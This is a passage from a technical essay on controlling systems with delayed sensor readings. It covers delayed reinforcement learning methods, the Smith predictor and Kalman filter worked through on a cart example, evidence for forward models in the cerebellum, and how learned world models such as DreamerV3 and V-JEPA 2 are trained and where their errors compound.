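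Other methods train the agent after the late readings have arrived, when the learner can look up what the state really was. ADRL (2024) uses this to learn a second version of the task with a shorter delay. For a delay of 10 steps, it might also learn values for a delay of 2, whose record holds only two commands, and use them as training targets for the longer delay. Zhan (2026), *Reinforcement Learning in Time-delay System*, estimates a gain in sample efficiency on the order of 4⁸ = 65,536 for a task with 4 actions, though a gain that large is unlikely in practice. The actor still takes the full record as input. In noisy systems, values learned at a very short delay also depend on information that the agent won't have when it acts, so choosing the shorter delay means trading sample efficiency against accuracy.

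In BPQL (2023), the critic evaluates actions in the original state space, without a command record. The actor still needs the record because it has to act before the true state is available.

An agent can also learn by imitating an expert that acts without delay, as in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) and VDPO (2024). VDPO trains an expert on the undelayed task, then trains the delayed policy to choose the same actions from the augmented state. Imitation usually takes less data than trial and error. But the delayed policy still has to learn what to do across the whole augmented state space, and Zhan's bound on the data this takes grows with the size of that space.

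Zhan also reports that VDPO, BPQL, ADRL and the 2022 imitation method all converge to the same solution, in which the delayed policy averages the expert's choices over the states the agent might be in. In a deterministic system the agent can be in only one state, so the delayed policy matches the expert's. In a noisy system, the average can be a bad policy. Suppose a pedestrian may have stepped left or right since the last reading. An expert that sees the pedestrian passes on the free side at full speed, so an agent that copies the expert will pick a side at random when it should slow down.

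Lee and colleagues proved in 2026 that an agent in a deterministic system can remove the redundancy by merging all augmented states that imply the same present state. The merging loses nothing, and the resulting problem is no larger than the undelayed one. Their algorithm, D²HPG, reconstructs undelayed experience from the late readings and trains an actor and a critic on it. It then trains the delayed actor to match the undelayed one, while also training it with BPQL. The table gives their scores for the humanoid, which has 17 controls.

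| Method | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, late readings only | 398 | 394 | 363 |
| SAC, augmented state | 629 | 521 | 341 |
| VDPO | 2,843 | 2,189 | 791 |
| BPQL | 3,163 | 2,890 | 1,198 |
| D²HPG | 3,321 | 2,996 | 1,830 |

Plain SAC gained little from the augmented state here, and nothing at d = 20. The augmented state restores the Markov property, which makes the problem solvable in principle, but a million training steps were far too few for SAC to solve it. The scores are averaged over all of training, so they depend on how fast an agent learns as well as how well it performs at the end. D²HPG's lead is clearest at long delays, and VDPO beat it on some other bodies at d = 5 and d = 10.

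D²HPG assumes a constant delay, and its shortcut is exact only when there is no noise. When Lee and colleagues added random errors of 10% of full strength to the commands, its scores fell by 16% to 35% across five tasks, slightly more than BPQL's did on most of them. Predicting the present state may work better for much longer delays. In *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this approach scored higher than three augmentation methods at a delay of 128 steps.

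### When each reading shows only part of the state

Discarding overtaken readings is safe only if every reading shows the full state, so that the newest one makes the older ones obsolete. The cart's state is only partially observable because its camera shows position but not speed, so an older frame that arrives late can still help the agent work out the speed.

Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, show that even a running belief about the present can lose information the agent needs. Their example amounts to a lamp with a switch. At each step a sensor reports whether someone has flipped the switch, so the lamp's state depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. If the report for step 3 is missing, the agent can only put the chance that the lamp is on at 50%, and the reports for steps 4 and 5 don't change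 that. When report 3 arrives, the agent can work out whether the lamp is on by combining it with the other two reports, but not if it kept only its 50% belief.

The agent therefore has to keep the readings themselves, with timestamps so that it can put them in order. It also saves its belief from just before the earliest missing reading. When that reading arrives, the agent recomputes from the saved belief, using a filter built on a world model. It can discard everything older. If no reading is more than D steps late, the buffer holds at most D readings. If the maximum delay is very long or unknown, the designer can set a limit, but the agent then loses any reading that arrives after the limit.

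## Choosing between an engineered predictor and a learned one

An agent that keeps a record of its recent commands still needs a model to turn them into an estimate of the present state. Engineers have written such models by hand since the 1950s, and AI researchers now train them on data. Animals are a useful comparison for both because they move quickly and accurately despite delayed sensory feedback.

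### The Smith predictor

Otto Smith published his predictor in 1957 for industrial processes in which a change at the input takes a long time to show up at the sensor. The designer first chooses a controller that would work well without any delay, then feeds it a corrected signal in place of the late reading. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, writes this signal as

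$$y_f = y - y_n + y_0,$$

where $y$ is the late reading, $y_0$ is a model's output for the present moment, and $y_n$ is the same output held back by the assumed delay.

The formula creates two feedback loops. In the inner loop, which runs through the model, each new command changes $y_0$ at once, so the controller can respond to the expected effect without waiting for the sensor. The outer loop compares the late reading with $y_n$, the model's prediction for the moment of that reading, and the difference is the residual. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, the residual is zero and the controller acts as it would without a delay. Otherwise the residual corrects the controller, but only after the delay has passed.

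Suppose a motor moves the cart by a commanded distance at each step, so that

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t,$$

where x is the distance from the mark in centimetres and u is the command. The camera is five steps late, and each command is a move back towards the mark by half of the apparent distance. The cart starts at rest, 100 cm away. The table shows where it goes under three arrangements.

| Step | Late reading only | Smith predictor, exact model | Smith predictor, motor delivers 80% |
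|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | −50 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 5 | −150 | 3.1 | 22.5 |
| 8 | −225 | 0.4 | 12.3 |
| 10 | −150 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| 17 | 462.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

With only the late reading, the cart overshoots the mark by 225 cm, then swings back to 462.5 cm on the original side, and the swings keep growing. To stop them from growing, the controller must command less than about 0.285 of the apparent distance (exactly, 2 cos(5π/11)). The fastest setting with no overshoot is 0.067, which shrinks the remaining distance by about a sixth per step.

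In this system, $y_0 - y_n$ is the sum of the last five commands. After the first step, the reading is still 100 cm but the record contains a command of −50, so the controller works from 50 cm and commands −25. The distance halves at every step.

The last column shows the effect of a wrong model, which assumes the motor delivers 100% of each command when it delivers only 80%. By step 5 the controller estimates that 3.1 cm remain, but the cart is still 22.5 cm from the mark. At step 6 the camera delivers the first reading that reflects a command, and it shows 60 cm where the model predicted 50 cm. The 10 cm residual gets the cart moving again. The cart still reaches the mark, but in the long run it closes about a fifth of the remaining distance per step instead of half.

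The loop tolerates large errors of this kind, staying stable until the motor delivers about 2.2 times the commanded distance. *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020) reports a similar result from simulations of an industrial process. A Smith predictor performed slightly worse when the true process differed from the model, but still better than a standard controller without a predictor.

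A steady disturbance is harder to handle. If a slope rolls the cart away from the mark by 1 cm per step, the controller has to command −1 cm at every step to hold it still. The last five commands then add up to −5 cm, although the cart hasn't moved, and the cart comes to rest 7 cm from the mark instead of the 2 cm it would without the delay. Engineers have since modified the predictor to handle such systems.

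### Wrong delays and unstable systems

An error in the assumed delay can do more harm than an error in the motor's strength. If the camera is seven steps late but the predictor assumes five, the cart never settles and ends up swinging about 14 cm to either side of the mark, in a cycle that repeats every six steps.

Wafi proves a condition that rules this out for stable linear systems. If the model is exact apart from its delay, the loop is stable whenever

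$$|d - \hat d| \cdot \|s\,\Phi_0\|_\infty < 1.$$

Here $d$ and $\hat d$ are the true and assumed delays in seconds, and $\Phi_0$ describes how the loop would follow its target without a delay. The second factor measures how fast the loop is, in the worst case over all frequencies. For a loop that closes its gap exponentially with time constant λ, this factor is 1/λ, so any delay error shorter than λ is safe. A faster controller therefore needs a more accurate delay estimate. The theorem doesn't cover the cart, which doesn't return to any position by itself, but the cart behaves similarly. Halving the distance at each step corresponds to a λ of about 1.4 steps, and the loop tolerates a delay error of one step but not two.

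The original design also assumes that the delay is constant. *Control compensation based on upper bound delay in networked control systems* adapts the design to networks by basing the assumed delay on the longest one expected. This isn't necessary if the readings are timestamped.

A harder limit is that a Smith predictor cannot stabilise an unstable system. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022) explain in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* that this is because the predictor's internal model runs on commands alone and is never reset by a reading. For a pole balanced on its end, a tiny error in the model's angle would grow until the prediction was useless. Cao and colleagues make one exception, for a system that only adds up its commands, like the cart in the example. The exception does not cover a frictionless cart under acceleration commands, which adds them up twice, because a small error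 in the model's velocity would make its position drift for ever.

### Noisy readings and the Kalman filter

The Smith predictor takes each reading at face value, which is a poor policy when readings are noisy. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, weighs each reading against a prediction. For a linear system it computes

$$\text{estimate} = \text{prediction} + K \times (\text{reading} - \text{predicted reading}),$$

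where the gain K depends on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are. Suppose the model predicts that the cart is at 50 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and the camera shows 56 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm. The variances are 9 and 36, so K = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and the estimate is 51.2 cm. Its standard deviation is 2.7 cm, better than either source alone. If the noise is Gaussian, no other estimator has a smaller average squared error.

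With late readings, the filter estimates where the cart was five steps ago. A predictor then applies the five recorded commands to bring that estimate up to date. If the effect of each command varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the five steps raise the variance from 7.2 to 12.2 cm², and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 3.5 cm. So the delay makes the estimate somewhat less accurate even with the best possible model.

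Cao and colleagues prove that the best trade-off between relying on the model and relying on the sensor is the same with or without a delay. A designer can therefore tune the filter as if there were no delay. The filter also suits unstable systems, because every reading corrects its running estimate.

Both designs rely on the record of commands. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (Li, Sarma and colleagues, 2023) models a hand tracking a moving object with a sensor that is one step late. The tracking error multiplies by α at each step if the controller does nothing. A controller that only scales the late reading can't keep the error under control once α reaches 2, but one that also remembers its last command and subtracts its effect can do so for any α. Li and colleagues offer this as a reason why brains have so many connections running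 backwards from motor to sensory areas.

### Prediction in animal movement

Estimates of the visual delay in human movement vary with the task and the method. Cao and colleagues give 110 to 160 ms, well below the 200 to 300 ms that Volkinshtein and Meir give for primates.

To predict the result of a movement, the brain needs an internal copy of the motor command it sent, which neuroscientists call an efference copy. Hermann von Helmholtz argued for something like it in the nineteenth century, based on how people see when their eyes move. The scene stays still when they move their eyes normally, but it seems to jump when they gently push on one eyeball with a finger, because the eye has moved without a command to the eye muscles.

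Miall, Weir and colleagues (1993), in *Is the cerebellum a smith predictor?*, proposed that efference copies feed a Smith predictor in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. In their account, the cerebellum forms two models. The first, corresponding to $y_0$, quickly predicts what a movement will feel or look like. The second, corresponding to $y_n$, delays a copy of that prediction until the real feedback arrives, so that the brain can compare the two for the same moment. The difference is used to correct the movement and to train the first model, whereas Smith's model was fixed.

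Cao and colleagues point out that a Smith predictor can't be the whole explanation, because the cerebellum also helps people stand upright, and a standing body is unstable. They suggest that a filter-based estimator would do better, but doubt that experiments could distinguish the two.

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan, in *Forward dynamic models in human motor control*, looked for signs of such an estimator in people's mistakes. Eight people each made 300 arm movements in the dark, seeing the arm for two seconds before each movement. They moved up to 30 cm, stopped when they heard a tone, and then used the other hand to place a cursor where they thought their thumb was. They tended to overestimate how far they had moved, by an amount that grew to 0.9 cm over the first second of movement and then slowly shrank.

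If people had relied on their commands alone, the error should have kept growing. A model based on sensation alone also failed to reproduce the pattern. A Kalman filter reproduced it once the researchers made its forward model exaggerate the force on the arm. They chose that exaggeration to match the overestimates, so the better evidence is the error's rise and fall, which comes from sensory feedback gradually correcting a faulty prediction. *An internal model for sensorimotor integration* (1995), the *Science* version of the study, describes the results as direct support for an internal model, but the results don't show where in the brain it is.

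### Disturbing the cerebellum during a reach

Miall, Christensen and colleagues (2007), in *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum*, tested directly whether this part of the brain estimates the state of the arm. Thirty-two people moved their right arm slowly to the right while goggles blocked their view. After an unpredictable wait, a sound told them to reach quickly for a target they had seen earlier. To aim correctly, they had to know where their moving hand was. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters applied three magnetic pulses over the cerebellum between the sound and the reach to briefly disrupt its activity.

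The pulses increased the average error at the end of the reach by 23.7%. Pulses over the neck, the motor cortex and the parietal cortex had smaller effects, as did startling noises. The direction of the errors is more informative, because it fits a reach planned from an old hand position, which is wrong only if the hand is moving. Reaches began about 5° clockwise of their normal course, and when another group started with the arm moving left, they began about 3° anticlockwise. When people held the arm still before reaching, the direction hardly changed. From the angles, Miall and colleagues calculated that the brain was using a position 4 cm behind the true one, or 138 ms out of date.

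The pulses also startled people into reaching about 93 ms sooner, which changes where the reach starts. But startling noises shortened reaction times almost as much without changing the direction, so the startle probably doesn't explain the result. The experiment is good evidence that the cerebellum helps estimate the hand's present position, but it can't show whether that estimate froze during the pulses or the brain fell back on late sensory signals.

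### Does the brain learn through its forward model?

People also adapt when the relation between their movements and what they see changes, for instance when an experimenter rotates a cursor's path on a screen. On the standard account, errors first update a forward model, which the brain then uses to choose better commands. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020) argue in *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning* that the errors change the policy directly.

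They tested this with mirror-reversed feedback, for which the two accounts predict different behaviour. Suppose the hand lands slightly to the right of a target, so the mirrored cursor appears slightly to the left. People normally correct for landing too far left by aiming further right, but under mirror reversal this makes the error bigger. A policy updated by the old rule will therefore get worse with practice. People's unconscious adaptation matched direct policy learning, not learning through a forward model.

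Other evidence still points to prediction. Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* that people adapted to a rotated cursor even when they controlled it by pressing on a fixed handle, with their hands still. This suggests that the brain compared the cursor with a prediction made from the motor command. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* that unconscious adaptation has at least two parts. One part recalibrates movements using the gap between predicted and actual sensation, and delaying the feedback by 1.5 seconds almost eliminates this recalibration. A second part adjusts where people aim and persists despite the delay.

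The dispute is about learning, so it has little bearing on the 2007 experiment. A brain could use a forward model to estimate where the hand is now and still improve its commands by a more direct method. Engineers can also borrow from the cerebellum without settling the dispute. In 2021 Abadía and colleagues used a spiking neural network (one whose units communicate in brief pulses) modelled on the cerebellum to control a robot arm under variable delays.

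### What a learned model changes

A world model can replace Smith's hand-written model in the loop. The main reason to use one is that some systems are too complicated to describe by hand. Nobody can write a couple of equations that predict how a towel will move in a robot's gripper or how a street will look from a car a second from now.

A learned model can also adjust to some changes without retraining. If its training data include motors of different strengths and its input includes recent commands and readings, it can infer that the current motor is at 80% strength and predict accordingly. It can't adjust this way to changes the data don't cover, but it may still make confident predictions.

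The biggest loss is in what designers can prove. Wafi's delay condition applies only to linear controllers, so designers can't use its formula directly with a neural network. They can approximate the network by a linear controller near one operating point, but the guarantee then holds only near that point. Wafi also gives a condition that guarantees stability for a neural policy under any constant delay. This condition limits how sharply the policy's output can change with its input, and it requires a system that would settle without control. It also applies to a policy that acts on the delayed state, with no Smith predictor.

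The table compares the three. Its middle column is partly conjecture, given the disagreements above.

| | Engineered predictor | Animal motor control | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Known physics and measured constants | Evolution and practice | Recorded experience |
| Range of situations | Those that the equations describe | Very wide, including new tools and loads | Those that resemble the training data |
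| Speed of adaptation | None, unless the designer adds a way to re-estimate the constants | Often within tens of movements | Immediate for changes it can infer from recent history, otherwise slow |
| Provable stability | Yes, for linear systems with limited model error | None | Rare, and only under restrictive conditions |
| When the delay changes | May oscillate unless it knows the new delay | Movements become less accurate | A one-step model can run for more steps; a model trained for one fixed delay needs new training |
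| Readability of the variables | Each has a physical meaning and a unit | Researchers infer them from behaviour and brain activity | Often none has a fixed meaning |
| Cost of a model error | Slow settling or oscillation, which the designer can calculate beforehand | A misdirected movement, which later feedback partly corrects | Hard to predict, and possibly large in unfamiliar situations |

### Learning only what the physics misses

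A system can be partly engineered and partly learned. Wafi combines an engineered Smith predictor with a learned policy. Wafi trained the policy in a simulation of a slow industrial process with a time constant of 156 seconds and no delay, then added the predictor. The policy alone worked for delays below about 20 seconds and deteriorated at longer ones. With the predictor, it tracked its target about equally well at all the delays shown.

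Those runs with the predictor used an unstable version of the process, and a Smith predictor can't stabilise an unstable process. A short run may still look fine, probably because errors in this process grow slowly, by a factor of 2.7 every 156 seconds. Wafi presents the runs as evidence of tracking in the cases tested, not as proof of stability, and notes that training alone doesn't guarantee stability.

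The opposite arrangement keeps the known physics and trains a network to predict the errors that remain. In the cart example, the first command was −50 cm, the model predicted a reading of 50 cm, and the camera showed 60 cm. A few such readings are enough to fit a correction of −0.2 times the command. The corrected model predicts that the cart will move 80% of the commanded distance, and once the controller scales up its commands to match, the remaining distance halves at every step again. A network trained without the physics would also have to learn that each movement adds to the previous position, which the physics model already includes.

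A small correction is also easier to keep safe. Suppose engineers know the motor's strength to within 30% and cap the learned correction at 30%. In the worst case, the true strength is 1.3/0.7 = 1.86 times the corrected model's value. That is below the limit of about 2.2 at which the cart becomes unstable, so no fixed correction within the cap can destabilise it, however badly the training went. The argument doesn't cover a correction that keeps changing while the cart runs.

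The same caution applies to learning the delay. Wafi shows how to estimate it from a recording by adjusting the assumed delay until the model's output matches the readings. The method converges on the true delay if it starts close enough, the rest of the model is right, and the recording contains enough movement. If the cart stood still throughout, every delay would fit equally well. The proof covers only a fixed recording, so a predictor that updates its delay during operation would need a separate proof.

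An engineered predictor suits a system like the cart, with known physics and a delay that is constant or timestamped. It should include a Kalman filter if the readings are noisy or the system is unstable. A fully learned model makes sense when nobody can write the equations, the training data cover the situations the agent will meet, and the model's mistakes either do little harm or are caught by another safeguard. For cases in between, the engineered model's residuals are a good guide. A learned correction is probably worth the trouble if they vary with the command or the state, as the cart's missing 20% does, but if they look like sensor noise, there is nothing left for a network to learn.

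## Training a forward model and limiting its errors

A designer who can't write equations for the system has to choose what the model should predict, which recordings to train it on, and how far ahead to rely on it. A model accurate to a centimetre over one control step can be badly wrong after the d steps between the last reading and the present, so much of the work is making the longer predictions more accurate.

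### What to predict

The cart's model could predict the next camera image, pixel by pixel. Such predictions need no labels, and people can look at them. But much of an image is irrelevant to control or unpredictable. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A pixel loss penalises the model for getting these positions wrong.

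At the other extreme, the model could predict only what affects the reward, such as the cart's distance from the mark. Zhu points out that a model need capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. But a model that tracks only the distance to one mark is no use once the cart also has to avoid people on the track. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes a training phase that prevents the model from becoming this narrow by keeping task rewards from shaping it and using a separate predictor to learn them.

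Most current systems instead predict the next compressed internal state, usually called the latent state. They differ mainly in how they keep useful information in it.

### The recurrent state-space model in Dreamer

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, splits the latent state into a deterministic memory $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. At each step it computes

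$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{prior:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{posterior:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The memory combines the previous latent state with the last command, and can carry facts that no single image shows, such as the cart's speed. The prior is a forecast of $z_t$ made before the new image arrives. The posterior also uses that image. Suppose the cart is rolling towards a junction that sends it left or right at random. The prior should give each direction a probability of 0.5. If the new image shows the cart bearing left, the posterior might give left a probability of 0.9.

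While images are arriving, the model draws $z_t$ from the posterior. To simulate the future, it draws $z_t$ from the prior, so it needs only a list of actions and no new images. Because $z_t is sampled, each simulated run goes either left or right rather than averaging the two. Other networks predict the reward, the image and whether the episode continues ($c_t$) from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

All the parts train together on recorded sequences, with the loss

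$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_t = {} & -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \\
& + \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]\big) + 0.1\,\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,]\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is small when the latent state has enough information to reconstruct the image, the reward and the continuation signal. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior is from the prior. At the junction it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

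The label sg marks a quantity that training holds fixed. The first KL term therefore changes only the forecast, moving the prior towards the posterior. The second changes the posterior, making the latent state easier to forecast. Its weight is only 0.1 because training could make $z_t$ perfectly predictable by leaving no information in it. The floor of 1 nat guards against the same failure by switching off both terms when the divergence, summed over all the variables in $z_t$, falls below that level.

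DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with these settings fixed. Given five images and a list of actions, its model could predict the next 45 frames of a maze or a walking robot.

*MuDreamer* (2024) explains that reconstruction forces all the information in the image through the latent state, whether or not the agent needs it. The paper presents a variant that drops reconstruction.

### Predicting features without images

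The V-JEPA 2 line of work also avoids reconstruction. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained a network to predict the encoder's features for the hidden parts, not their pixels. This objective has a shortcut too, because prediction is trivial if the encoder gives every video the same features. To prevent that collapse, they took the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) notes that such models can still collapse, though less readily than earlier ones.

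The encoder doesn't take actions as input, so it isn't a forward model on its own. Assran and colleagues therefore froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next frame's features from the current features, the robot arm's position and the action. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of robot video.

V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, were trained on the same robot data and then used to choose actions for a real arm by predicting their results. Cosmos took four minutes per action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidate actions. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in picking up and placing a cup in 80% of trials, and Cosmos in none. These percentages are rough because each task had only ten trials. This was also apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so better methods might narrow the gap.

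The newest model in the line is much larger. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell so regularly with training compute that a curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters forecast the errors of the larger ones to within about 1%. Without training for the specific tasks, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a target in 27%. Choosing actions took several seconds on multiple GPUs, which would be far too slow for the cart.

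People also can't view predicted features directly, as *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out. Zholus and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn the features into video, but it also has to fill in three of every four frames. An error in the video may therefore come from the decoder rather than the forward model.

### Data that show what actions do

Robot recordings often consist of successful demonstrations. Suppose that in every recorded run an operator brakes a cart over the last two metres and stops it on the mark. Because the cart always brakes near the mark, a model can fit the data perfectly by learning that carts slow down there whatever the command. Such a model will predict that the cart slows down near the mark even when the command is to accelerate.

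*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia et al., 2026) reports failures of this sort in five agents that had learned Pong with world models. Each model produced plausible games when the agent's own policy chose the actions, but when a separately trained policy chose them, the ball vanished or reversed in mid-air, and one model failed to respond properly to the paddle commands.

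Recording varied actions, including failures where these are safe, helps limit a forward model's errors. V-JEPA 2-AC's training data included both successes and failures but few large movements, so Assran and colleagues limited each planned action to about 13 cm. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) inserted short bursts of random actions into expert runs. Their model's error in predicting a simulated humanoid 100 steps ahead still more than doubled when the test actions were entirely random.

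Varied data don't help if the logging program pairs each late frame with the command sent when the frame arrives, because the frame shows the effect of an earlier command. For example, the cart's motor moves it by a commanded distance at each step. If its camera is five steps late and the commands are random and independent, the best-fitting model will predict that commands have no effect.

The timing error is harder to notice when each random command lasts for 50 steps. In that case, 45 of every 50 labels still happen to be right, and the fitted motor has 90% of its true strength. An engineer might mistake this for a slightly weak motor, correct the strength, and never find the timing error.

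The log should match each frame with the command that was acting when the camera took it, which requires timestamps and an allowance for execution delay. Assran and colleagues avoided this matching by defining each action as the measured change in the gripper's position between two frames. This label describes the actual movement but leaves out any lag between command and movement. On the real robot, they waited for each action to finish before sending the next. An agent that can't wait needs a model trained on the commands themselves.

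### How errors compound

Suppose that a model's prediction for one step is never off by more than e, and that two states a distance δ apart are never more than Lδ apart one step later, if the action is the same. L measures the system's sensitivity, and mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant. If the prediction is off by $E_k$ after k steps, the next step can stretch that error to $L E_k$ and add a new error of up to e:

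$$E_{k+1} \le L\,E_k + e.$$

Starting from an exact reading, so that $E_0 = 0$, the error is at most e after one step, e(1 + L) after two and e(1 + L + L²) after three. After d steps,

$$E_d \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{d-1}) = e\,\frac{L^d - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply d × e when L = 1. The table shows the bound for e = 0.01.

| Sensitivity | 1 step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
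| L = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| L = 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 2.0 | about 20,000 |

With L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1 because earlier errors shrink at each step. A tank that settles to a fixed temperature is an example. A balanced pole has L above 1, and according to *Beyond Myopic World Models*, so do most tasks in which a robot touches things.

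*SJEPA* (2026) shows that an error of $E_0$ in the starting state can add up to $L^d E_0$ to the prediction error after $d$ steps. With $L = 1.1$, an initial error of 0.05 can grow to about 1.1 after 32 steps, so a noisy initial reading can cause as much error as a poor model.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound for random systems, in which L is the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real system's. It also shows that the bound is exact for some linear systems.

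The bound is a worst case and is often very pessimistic. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) notes that it allows for no cancellation between errors. If L = 1 and the errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.01 and no preferred direction, the typical error after 32 steps is about 0.06 instead of 0.32. But learned models often repeat the same mistake. If the model overestimates the motor's strength, every prediction on the way to the mark is wrong in the same direction, and the errors add up in full.

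The bound can also be too low. It assumes that the one-step error stays within e in every state, but tests measure that error only on recorded states, and it can grow as a rollout drifts away from them.

### Training for longer predictions

The most direct remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. A multi-step loss starts from a real state, feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and penalises the error at every step. This trains the model to correct its own mistakes. When L is above 1, the multi-step loss also gives more weight to early errors, which affect the final prediction most, whereas a one-step loss weights all errors equally.

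V-JEPA 2-AC's training included a two-step loss of this kind. Zholus and colleagues also began with a two-step loss and tested their models on reaching around an obstacle. Larger models were only slightly better, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. After they extended the loss to ten steps, performance rose steadily with training compute. They raised the image resolution at the same time, so the longer loss may not account for all of the improvement.

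Long multi-step losses take a lot of compute because training has to backpropagate through every prediction, and they become unstable as the chain of predictions grows. Zholus and colleagues therefore used the ten-step loss only in the last phase of training. The extra compute was worthwhile only for fairly large training runs.

A model can also predict a later state without predicting the steps in between. The model in *Beyond Myopic World Models* takes the starting observation and a list of actions and predicts the final observation in a single pass. This suits an agent with late readings, which mainly needs to know the state d steps after the last reading. Wu and colleagues used direct prediction for their delayed agents. The table compares mean squared errors on a simulated walking humanoid. The chained model is an existing design that processes the actions in sequence.

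| Model | Longest horizon in training | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Chained | 100 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Direct | 100 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The model with the best one-step predictions had the worst predictions by step 16. Most of the improvement at long range came from the longer training horizon, since the chained model gained nearly as much from it as the direct model did.

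Direct prediction keeps errors from feeding into later predictions, but the effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. The model also calculates each prediction separately, so its predictions for steps 40 and 41, for example, may be inconsistent. The experiments measured only prediction, so they don't show whether an agent would act better with the direct model.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

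The agent cannot use any of these methods to judge how far to trust a particular prediction. That depends on why the prediction is uncertain. At the junction, the cart may go left or right, however many runs the model is trained on. Statisticians call this randomness in the world aleatoric uncertainty. If the recordings never show the cart braking on a wet track, the uncertainty about how it will brake there is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data. Adding a few wet runs would reduce it.

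A model can represent randomness by predicting a distribution, as Dreamer's prior does, or a mean and a variance. A network trained on squared error to give a single answer would predict that the cart ends up between the two tracks, where it never goes. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA both give single answers. The similarly named *VJEPA* (2026) predicts distributions over features, but *From Generation to Simulation* reports that the evidence for it is so far limited to theory and toy experiments. Using distributions also takes more computing time, because the agent has to sample many rollouts to see the range of outcomes.

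A predicted variance says little about missing data, since the network learned it from the same recordings. The usual remedy is an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Where they have plenty of data they should agree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats disagreement as a warning that the model may be extrapolating. If network i predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the two kinds of uncertainty add:

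$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } \sigma_i^2}_{\text{randomness}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu_i}_{\text{lack of data}}.$$

Suppose three networks predict that the cart will stop 48, 50 and 52 cm along the track, each with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Randomness contributes 9 cm² to the variance of the combined prediction, and disagreement between the networks contributes 2.7 cm². On a wet track they might predict 30, 50 and 70 cm with the same standard deviations, which raises the contribution from disagreement to 267 cm². The agent should leave a few centimetres of margin in the first case, but on the wet track it should slow down, and its designers should collect data from runs on wet track.

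Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error. For example, networks trained on the misaligned log would all wrongly predict that commands have no effect. Small ensembles can also miss uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the common choice of five networks as inadequate for long rollouts and uses 100. An ensemble of that size is practical with small networks, but hardly with networks of 8 billion parameters each.

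*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concludes that the known remedies help with compounding error but none removes it. It proposes the more realistic aim of a model whose errors stay bounded, whose stated confidence is accurate, and whose mistakes don't spoil the decisions that depend on it.

### Accurate predictions and poor control

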